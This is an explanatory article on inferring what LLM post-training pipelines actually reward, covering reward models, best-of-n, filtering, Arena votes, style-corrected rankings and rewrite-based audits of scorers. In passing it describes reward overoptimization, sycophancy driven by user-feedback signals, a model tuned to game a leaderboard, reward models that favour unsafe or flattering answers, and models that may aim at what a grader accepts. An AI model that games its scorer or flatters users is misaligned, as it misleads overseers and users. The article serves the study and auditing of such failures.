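# Inferring what a training pipeline actually rewards from the outputs it selects

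## What a training pipeline selects for, and why it has to be inferred

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained in two phases. During pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. During post-training, its developers turn that predictor into an assistant. Much of post-training works by selection. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer ranks them, and training makes answers like the high-ranking ones more likely. The scorer can be a reward model (a model trained on human or AI preferences to give a prompt and response a numerical score), a judge (a language model prompted to grade a response or choose between two), a rule-based grader that checks an answer against a known solution, or a crowd of human voters.

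Developers choose a scorer because they want correct, helpful or safe answers, but scorers often respond to other things too. OpenAI, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal for a "nerdy" personality, which scored creature metaphors highly although nobody had meant it to. What a scorer actually rewards has to be inferred from evidence, and that evidence depends on where in the pipeline the selection takes place.

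### Where selection happens

Selection usually starts with people comparing answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise preference labels. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the labels were already noisy before OpenAI trained a reward model on them.

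From such labels developers train the reward model. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's labels as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since labellers compare answers to one prompt at a time. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

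The formula also doesn't show why A won. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The first is long, uses paragraphs and bold type, and invents an "autumn hormone", while the second is short, plain and correct. FsfairX, an openly available reward model, scores the first −3.0312 and the second −3.0468. Under Bradley–Terry, that is only a 50.4% preference for the wrong answer, but a pipeline that keeps the higher-scoring answer will always choose it over the correct one.

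Reinforcement learning is the most common way to use the scores in training. The model answers a prompt, the scorer rates the answer, and an update raises the probability of highly rated answers and lowers that of poorly rated ones. Without a constraint, this process would push the model towards whatever gets the top score, however strange, so developers keep it close to the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training step. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard objective as maximising the average score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two models. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, while a smaller β lets it change more to raise its score.

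In practice, the score often combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that many weighted reward signals shape ChatGPT. An April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user) in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) scores answers with an open reward model and penalizes over-long ones, but only if their raw score is positive. Anyone who studied only the reward model would misjudge how the pipeline treats length.

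The scorer can also change during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers use rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, but no longer use reward models with a single numerical output for the rest. Instead, the model in training judges answers itself using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its writing at the same time. Because the judge keeps changing, an auditor's findings about it may no longer hold a week later.

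The update rule can also add criteria that no scorer contains. Many pipelines use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and rates every answer against the group's average. Chaudhry (2026) points out in *Is it RL or Data?* that a prompt teaches the model nothing when the answers in its group are all right or all wrong, so the algorithm in effect drops the easiest and hardest prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that the original algorithm also divides each answer's share of the update by the answer's length. A long wrong answer is therefore penalised less than a short one, and the model drifts towards longer wrong answers. The grader in such a pipeline may check only correctness, so inspecting it would not reveal this effect.

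Best-of-n sampling selects outputs without training the model. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the system keeps the best. A larger n makes selection stricter and moves the output distribution further from the reference model. The usual formula for the KL divergence from the reference model is log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for four samples and 3.17 for 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can be badly off, and that in one constructed example the error has no upper limit.

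Optimising hard against an imperfect score can eventually make answers worse, whether through best-of-n or reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, training proxy reward models on its labels, and optimising answers against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, then fell as the answers moved further from the reference model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that, in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developers allow. Under that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. A scorer trained on any realistic number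 of comparisons will therefore still depart from what its labellers wanted, and a pipeline that optimises hard against it selects partly for those departures.

In filtering, a model generates candidates, a scorer discards the weak ones, and the developers fine-tune a model on the rest as ordinary examples. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter on the method, counts filtering among the most used and least documented methods in the field. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes filtering between two rounds of reinforcement learning. The developers sampled four chains of reasoning per query from the first-round model, kept only those whose final answers passed the same grader as before, and retrained from the clean pretraining checkpoint on them. A quirk that the first round rewarded can reach the new model this way as plain text to imitate, with no score attached.

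A filter can select for more than its test checks. Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems and kept the correct ones. The 34 problems that were hard for the model produced only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. The verifier checked only correctness, but the resulting data set consisted overwhelmingly of answers to easy problems.

Public voting selects among whole models. On Arena, a website, visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The operators convert the votes into ratings with Bradley–Terry, so r is now the score of a model rather than a single answer. Companies also enter unreleased models under code names, and Arena's *FAQ* says the votes can influence which of these go forward. Under its earlier name, LMArena, the site said that votes had already changed how developers train their models and that it shares some of the data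 with them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) observes that a company which tests many variants in private and publishes only the winner is running best-of-n over models. In its simulation, testing 20 variants privately raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. This selection shapes models toward whatever voters respond to, including tone and layout, even if no reward model is trained on the votes.

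### Intended and effective objectives

The intended objective is what the designers meant the scorer to reward. The effective objective is the function of outputs that actually determines which ones training reinforces. It includes the effects of the scorer, the blend of signals, the penalties and the update rule. An unintended criterion is a feature that raises or lowers the score although the designers did not want it to.

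To apply that last definition, an auditor needs to know both that a feature moves the score and that the designers did not want it to. Measuring the scorer can establish the first, but the second depends on what the designers wanted. In *Rufus-Air*, length lowers some scores because the developers chose to penalise it. With FsfairX, formatting helped the autumn hormone answer outscore the correct one, although nobody had asked for formatting to count.

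The effective objective is a property of the pipeline, and even a perfect account of it would not establish what goal, if any, the trained model acquires. Suppose a pipeline rewards correct answers. The resulting model might aim at correctness, or at whatever it expects a grader to accept, and the two aims would produce similar behaviour in training as long as the grader makes no mistakes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it.

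Training can also spread traits that the effective objective doesn't reward, when those traits accompany something it does reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call these hitchhiker traits in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. So if a model becomes wordier during training, that is only weak evidence that any part of the pipeline rewarded length.

The developers of a pipeline know its intended objective and can read its code, but they still have to infer its effective objective much as outsiders do, though with better access. The part of the scorer that matters most is usually something no one wrote. FsfairX, for example, is small by current standards but has more than two million neurons, whose settings came from training on preference data. Human voters do not work from a written function either. Even when the grader is a few lines of readable code, the filter or the update rule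 can add criteria of its own.

### What an auditor may hold

Four kinds of access matter, and each opens up one approach.

- Logs of the candidate pool, that is, all the outputs the scorer compared, both selected and rejected. The auditor can compare the winners with the losers and look for attributes (describable features such as length, bold text or agreement with the user) that set them apart.
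- The right to query the scorer. The auditor can edit an output, submit both versions and see whether the score moves. Two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute form a counterfactual pair.
- The scorer's weights, if the scorer is a model. The auditor can then read its internals and look for the features that feed into the score.
- The trained model, preferably with its reference model. The auditor can work back from what changed in the model's behaviour to a reward that would explain the change.

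A developer may hold all four, but an outsider often has only the trained model. However, the reward model behind *Rufus-Air* is public, so anyone can query it or examine its internals, and Arena publishes part of its voting data. Logs also tend to be incomplete. A filtered data set contains only the examples that were kept, so an auditor who receives nothing else can't compare them with the rejected ones.

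### A running example

In a simple example, a pipeline's outputs differ only in whether they are correct or wrong, long or short, and bold or plain. The scorer gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for bold text. Length does not affect the score. The designers wanted to reward only correctness, so bold text is an unintended criterion.

Half of the outputs are correct. About length, 80% of the correct outputs are long, perhaps because a full derivation takes space, compared with only 20% of the wrong ones. Half of the outputs are bold, independently of everything else, so each row of the table divides evenly between bold and plain.

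| Output | Share of all outputs | Score if bold | Score if plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 40% | 3 | 2 |
| Correct and short | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong and long | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 40% | 1 | 0 |

This scorer does better than FsfairX did with the autumn leaves. It never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one because of bold text, which only decides between answers that are equally right or equally wrong.

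An auditor who can't see the scoring rule will find that long answers are far more common among the winners in the logs than among the losers, and length is about the easiest attribute to measure. Bold answers also win more than their share. Only one of these attributes earns points, but the auditor can't tell from the logs which one. Examining the trained model doesn't settle the question either, because the model will probably write longer answers than it used to whether length earned points or only accompanied correctness.

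## Comparing selected outputs with rejected ones

Comparing selected outputs with rejected ones is the simplest audit, because it needs only the logs. It doesn't require querying the scorer or inspecting its internals, so it works even when the scorers are human voters, who have no weights to inspect and will rarely rate a thousand edited answers. It also works on a pipeline that has been shut down, if its developers kept the logs. If the logs contain final scores, those scores include every penalty and blended signal, such as the length penalty in *Rufus-Air*. The comparison also covers the outputs that training used, whereas rewriting experiments score text that the model might never have produced.

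However, as the running example showed, we cannot tell from logs alone whether an attribute earned points or merely occurred alongside one that did.

### Length

Researchers have studied length more than any other attribute, partly because it is easy to count. By 2023 several groups had noticed that answers grew longer during reinforcement learning from human feedback, and most treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained reward models, and then language models with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of long answers to open questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and machine-generated dialogue preferences (RLCD). On WebGPT the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments).

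To separate the effect of length from other improvements, "A Long Way to Go" sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores only within each bucket. If training had mostly improved the answers in other ways, scores within the buckets would have risen nearly as much as scores overall. The rise within buckets was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

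The team then dropped the reward model and rewarded a language model only for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred its WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training on the real reward model. On RLCD, the length-only reward did slightly better, at 64% against 63%. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the team sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training on length had evidently changed other features of the answers too.

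WebGPT's labellers chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, a mild preference. The reward model trained on their labels favoured length much more strongly, with a correlation of 0.72 between score and length among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models gave close to even odds on most training pairs, and that the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. When the researchers removed training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation fell close to zero on WebGPT and Stack but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. An auditor therefore needs logs of the reward model's own decisions, because the labels used to train it can make a strong bias look weak or hide it.

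Those models were small by today's standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reward models. Among human voters, however, longer answers still tend to win. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a leaderboard on which users of a chat application compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

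Voters may prefer a longer answer because it explains more or covers a case the shorter one left out, so none of this establishes that they want length for its own sake.

### Correcting rankings for style

Leaderboard operators met this problem early, because they wanted to rank models by substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for the votes on Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called; LMSYS was the research group running it. The correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

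P(A wins) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z measures how far their answers differ in style, and γ is the weight of style in the vote. For length, z starts as the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore gives 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS did the same for counts of headers, lists and bold passages, then put all the features on a common scale. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates both β, which a leaderboard publishes, and γ, which an auditor would use to see how much style sways the voters.

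Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. In an otherwise even match, one extra unit of length on the common scale gives a response a 56% chance of winning, and one extra unit of lists gives it about 51%. The correction left the top two models in place, but GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

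*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and emotional tone to the correction, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, about the same as headers, and the coefficient for emoji was close to zero. One of the models that dropped when the new correction was applied was an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This is a useful check because there is independent evidence of what the model's developers were aiming for. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the model as customised to optimise for human preference.

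The same kind of regression works on an AI judge. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled its verdicts as follows:

P(m beats b) = sigmoid(θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x)

The θ terms are the overall strengths of the model m and the baseline b. ΔL is the difference in length, σ is its standard deviation, and tanh makes each further increase in the difference matter less. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the formula, the team set ΔL to zero and recomputed every win rate to estimate how the judge would have voted if the answers had been equally long.

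"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested how easily a model could game the benchmark by telling the baseline model to be either concise or detailed. Depending on the instruction, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Correcting for length narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also changed the rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral-based model fell 8 places; each of its answers was the best of 16 samples, and they were more than twice as long as GPT-4's.

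The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. GPT-4 Turbo had probably overvalued length even by the standards of Arena's voters, who favour long answers themselves. Because of that preference, the higher correlation doesn't mean that the corrected benchmark measures only quality.

Such a coefficient averages over many kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues found that negative answers usually lost to neutral ones, but that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site stopped correcting its search leaderboard for style by default in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 Arena corrected for two biases that it could find only because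 its logs contained more than the text of the answers. In comparisons that began inside an ordinary chat, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns.

### The trait that is missing from the regression

In the running example, the pipeline doesn't reward length, yet long outputs average 2.1 points and short ones 0.9, a difference of 1.2. Outputs with bold text average 2.0 points and plain ones 1.0, a difference of 1.0. An auditor who ranks attributes by these differences will rank length above bold text, the unintended criterion that the pipeline actually rewards.

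Putting length and bold text into one regression still gives coefficients of 1.2 and 1.0, because the two are independent of each other in this pool. The regression gives the right answer only if it also includes correctness.

| Method | Correct | Long | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points the scorer really gives | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Regression on length and bold text | not included | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Regression on all three attributes | 2 | 0 | 1 |

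Correct answers make up 80% of the long outputs and 20% of the short ones. Correctness is worth 2 points, so length appears to be worth (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2 points. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias, and collecting more logs doesn't reduce it. It grows with the value of the omitted trait and with how closely that trait tracks the attribute under study.

When LMSYS's regression included formatting but not length, lists had a coefficient of 0.111. Adding length cut it to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers, or for whatever comes with them. The coefficient for bold text fell by two-thirds. Length itself had a coefficient of 0.249, and nobody knows how much of that would remain if the regression also included correctness. The model strengths β account for some of the difference in quality, since they measure how good each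 model is on average, but they don't account for whether a model's longer answers are also its better ones. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

An adversary can exploit the same weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's outputs to a few characters, except for answers that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The altered set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which was rightly low. But nearly all the losing outputs were now extremely short, so a plain regression attributed the losses to length, and the "corrected" win rate rose to 25.9%. Penalising large length coefficients reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

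Including more variables can also distort the results. Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suggests that people may associate a wait with careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could also be responsible. Correcting for loading time alone dropped the extended-thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th. That correction was fair if the wait itself impressed voters, but it removed credit the model had earned if its slower answers were also better reasoned. The auditor needs information from outside the logs to decide which variables belong in the regression.

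### Finding attributes nobody listed

All these regressions start from a list of attributes that someone thought to measure. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives the list from the data instead. It applies this method to seven preference data sets, including LMArena votes, Reddit upvotes and HH-RLHF, an early collection from Anthropic.

They began by converting both answers in each pair into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and subtracting one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network re-expressed each difference through 32 features, of which about four were active for any one pair. A feature's sign showed which answer had more of the trait. (Other researchers train sparse autoencoders on a scorer's own activations, but this one worked only on the text.)

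The autoencoder was not given the votes, so its features describe how the answers differ, and those differences limit what the votes can reveal. If both answers in every pair took a secular view, no number of votes would show whether people preferred a religious one. In PRISM, a data set that sampled answers from 21 models, the answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, which used a single model prompted to give answers with diverse values, they differed more in content.

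The team then named the features. They gave a language model five pairs in which a feature was especially strong, and it described what set the answers apart, for example "uses emojis". To test the description, a second model marked which answer, if either, fitted it better in each of 300 other pairs where the feature was active. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The team generated five descriptions per feature, kept the best, and discarded the feature if the correlation was not statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 features survived. Their descriptions are still approximate, as mean fidelity was 0.33 across all the features, where 1 would be a perfect match.

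Finally, they estimated each feature's association with the votes:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(α + β_j·z_j + γ·ℓ)

Here z_j is the value of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Length is the only control, so a feature's coefficient can still include the effect of any other trait that accompanies it.

The features predicted votes fairly well. Their average AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model the team trained on the same data. The features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The remaining third could include an unintended criterion, which the method would not detect.

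As a further check, the team used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The method therefore picks up some of the reasons people give, but the high rate for random features means that the matching was generous, and people are not always good at reporting why they chose something.

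In the LMArena data, with length held constant, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. Refusing the user's request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that data set. When the team read the pairs with the strongest values of this feature, they found refusals of toxic requests losing to answers that often complied. HH-RLHF's annotators had the opposite preference, and complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two data sets is therefore training on contradictory preferences about harmful requests.

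Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where picking at random scores 25%. The model scored 8.9%, so it systematically preferred unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the benchmark's other tests. This experiment is better evidence than any coefficient because it establishes that those pairs helped make the reward model unsafe. It doesn't isolate what the voters disliked, which might have been the refusal itself, a lecturing tone or the lack of an answer.

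In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that these answers lost because sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The result could easily have been misread as a dislike of environmentalism, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on those votes might still learn to mark down sustainability where it is relevant, since a model can pick up an association whether or not it reflects what people wanted.

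The method also leaves out correctness, the trait that caused the trouble in the running example. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate those votes and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. That is sensible for studying taste, but for a pipeline that trains on mathematics or code, correctness is the most important control variable and has to be measured another way, such as by checking each answer separately.

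In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the judgments and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. A language model receives one pair of answers at a time, with the winner marked, and proposes principles that could explain the choice. The algorithm groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and has a model apply each principle across the data. It discards principles that seldom apply or that predict the judgments badly, and ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones. Finally, to test the finished list, a model tries to reconstruct the judgments from it.

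On invented data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs or lemon to raspberry ice cream, the recovered principles were often close to the real ones. A harder test used human votes with every label reversed, so that the worse answer won. Using principles the method derived from 65 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so low agreement can result from a weak model applying the principles as well as from wrong principles.

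A list of principles can also give a good reconstruction and still be wrong. Findeis and colleagues call the result a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the data. Suppose that in the running example the higher-scoring output always wins. Among pairs that differ in length and have a winner, "prefer the longer answer" is right 86% of the time. Among pairs that differ in bold text, "prefer bold text" is right only 75% of the time. The algorithm's ranking rule would again place the false principle above the true one.

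Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five data sets, taking the top ten attributes from each method on each data set. Of the 50 attributes from their own method, 43 were statistically significant predictors of votes, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena voters' preference for Markdown and for unsafe answers, and tended to produce broad principles about creativity or clarity. But it did better on one of the five data sets, and 21 of its 50 attributes were still significant when the team put both sets into a single regression, so an auditor with the budget has reason to run both methods.

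### Why winners alone mislead

Every method described so far needs the rejected outputs, which a filtered data set lacks. An analysis of only the selected outputs can find relationships that did not exist in the candidate pool.

Suppose the pipeline in the running example keeps every output that scores at least 1. It then discards only the outputs that are both wrong and plain, which make up a quarter of the pool. Correctness and bold text were unrelated in the full pool, but they have a correlation of −0.5 among the kept outputs. Every wrong output that was kept is bold, because it needed the point for bold text to pass the filter, while only half of the correct outputs are bold. The filter produced this whole pattern, but an auditor might conclude that the model uses bold text to disguise its mistakes.

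Comparing the survivors is misleading even when their scores are available. Bold and plain survivors both average 2 points, so bold text seems to add nothing to the score, although the pipeline does unintentionally reward it. Long survivors still average 0.8 points more than short ones, even though length is not a real criterion.

One clue in the selected outputs is that two-thirds of them are bold, compared with half of the original pool, but an auditor who has never seen the pool can't know that two-thirds is high. If the model that wrote the candidates is still available, the auditor can get a baseline by sampling new answers from it to the same prompts.

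## Editing one feature and scoring again

An auditor who can query the scorer can change one attribute of an output and score both versions, without having to work out which other traits to control for. In the running example, a wrong, short, plain answer scores 0. If the auditor only lengthens it, it still scores 0. If the auditor only puts a phrase in bold instead, the score rises to 1. These two edits let the auditor separate the effect of length from that of bold text, which was not possible from the logs.

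The comparison works because everything else in the answer stays the same, including traits nobody has thought to measure. Both versions in a counterfactual pair are equally correct, so correctness can't distort the comparison as it did the regressions on logs. A reward model also gives the same text the same score every time, so a change in the score can only come from the edit.

Averaged over many answers, this change is the average treatment effect:

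ATE = E[R(with attribute) − R(without attribute)]

Here R is the score, and E is the average over the prompts and answers being studied. The logs hold only one version of each answer, so the auditor has to produce the other.

A few lines of code can make some edits exactly, such as adding or removing bold text or replacing the final boxed answer in a mathematical solution. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) replaces only that answer to test whether a reward model responds to correctness. Making a right answer wrong should lower the score, and the reverse edit should raise it. Such simple code can't make an answer more flattering or less technical, so auditors ask a language model to make those edits and change nothing else.

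### What else the rewriter changes

Language models often break that last instruction. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was told to change. In one case, the original answerer didn't understand the question and asked what "task rabbit" meant. When told to make the tone positive, GPT-4o also explained what Task Rabbit is. The score from ArmoRM, an open reward model, rose from 0.077 to 0.108, and a careless auditor would attribute the whole increase to the tone, even though the content had changed too.

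In the running example, suppose the rewriter changes length as asked but always adds bold text. The auditor starts with short answers, has the rewriter lengthen them, and then has it shorten the long versions again.

| Original short answer | Original score | Score once lengthened | Score once shortened again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct and bold | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
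| Wrong and bold | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the short answers were plain, and each of those gained a point. Lengthening therefore seems to add an average of 0.5 points, although length itself has no effect on the score.

Shortening long answers with the same rewriter also seems to gain 0.5. Half the answers in this pool are long, so the two errors cancel in the overall average. In a pool where 80% of the answers were short, they would leave a false length effect of 0.3.

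### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues correct for these side effects by rewriting the rewrite. The auditor compares the last two columns of the table and ignores the original score. Both versions have been through the rewriter and are bold, so the difference between their scores is the true effect of length, which is 0 in every row.

Write Re(y, 1) for the rewriter's version of answer y with the attribute, and Re(y, 0) for its version without. For each answer to prompt x, the method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), computes one of two differences:

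- If y lacks the attribute: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))
- If y has the attribute: R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

Averaging the first kind gives the effect on answers that lacked the attribute, and averaging the second gives the effect on answers that had it. The average over all answers estimates the average treatment effect (ATE).

The method relies on two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It may fix typos only some of the time, provided it is no more likely to fix them when lengthening an answer than when shortening one. The other is that the side effects add to the score independently of everything else:

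R = R₁(attribute, everything the rewriter leaves alone) + R₂(everything it disturbs)

When the auditor subtracts one rewrite's score from the other's, the R₂ terms cancel on average. Reber and colleagues prove that, if scores are bounded and the answers are independent draws from a population containing both kinds, the estimate is unbiased and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. Imperfect rewrites can therefore yield a correct estimate of the effect, but the auditor still has to check whether a particular rewriter meets the theorem's conditions.

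In the running example, this assumption fails if the rewriter adds bold text when lengthening and strips it when shortening. The double rewrite then compares a long bold answer with a short plain one and gives an estimated effect of 1, which is further from the truth than the 0.5 from a single rewrite. The other assumption would fail with a different scorer that rewards bold text only in long answers. Length would then have a true average effect of 0.5, because lengthening helps only the half of the answers that are bold. If the rewriter made every answer bold, the estimate would be 1.

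### Checking against known effects

Reber and colleagues tested the method on attributes whose effect they could predict. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. FsfairX gives lower scores to text with typos, but the first letter should not affect its scores. One review that began with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also removed the typos, and this version scored −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, and the score was still −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the data set, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of averages both became less accurate as the team added typos, while the double-rewrite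 estimate stayed close to zero.

A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since the length of a review should hardly affect whether it counts as positive. The team resampled the reviews until every positive one was long and every negative one was short. As they did, comparing averages made length look increasingly important. The estimated effect of length from a single rewrite drifted slightly below zero, and the estimate from a double rewrite didn't change.

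On real reward models, comparing averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and smaller ones for sentiment. Much of the apparent length bias in these models therefore came from other features that accompany length in the test data. The company NCSOFT had built a reward model to remove several of FsfairX's biases, including length. By the double-rewrite estimate, this model reduced length bias less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complex answers. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice with GPT-4o for the audit cost about $60.

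### From an effect to an unintended criterion

An earlier paper, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), used edits to explain a reward model's individual decisions. GPT-4o edited the answers in pairs that the model had ranked, making the winner worse or the loser better along 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. If an edit reversed the ranking, the attribute counted as strongly relevant to that decision, and otherwise as weakly relevant. An attribute's preference flip rate was the share of decisions that editing it could reverse.

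These explanations could distinguish between two reward models that both preferred an answer declining to identify the owner of a phone number. For one model, editing the answer's assertiveness, relevance or any of several other attributes was enough to reverse the ranking. For the other, among the edits that cut the score most, only those to sensitivity and informativeness reversed it. Jiang and colleagues concluded that only the second model was responding to the privacy risk. They also found that rewriting a refusal to help with betting on dog fights in disrespectful language raised its score, which no designer would have wanted.

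A flip rate depends on the gap between the two answers as well as on the attribute, so it can't serve as an effect size. The method also used single rewrites with no correction for side effects. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations more strictly. If the behaviour named in an explanation is why an answer won, adding it to the losing answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the winner should lower the winner's. Requiring both results protects against a rewriter that polishes everything, because polish would raise the winner's score instead of lowering it.

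Across three reward models, 19% to 23% of the contrastive explanations passed both parts. When GPT-4o was just asked to explain the ranking, 35% to 38% of its explanations passed. When He and colleagues trained smaller language models to prefer explanations that had passed, those models reached 38% to 48%, so more than half of the best explainer's accounts still failed. Some failures may come from botched edits, but a plausible explanation of a ranking needs testing before anyone acts on it.

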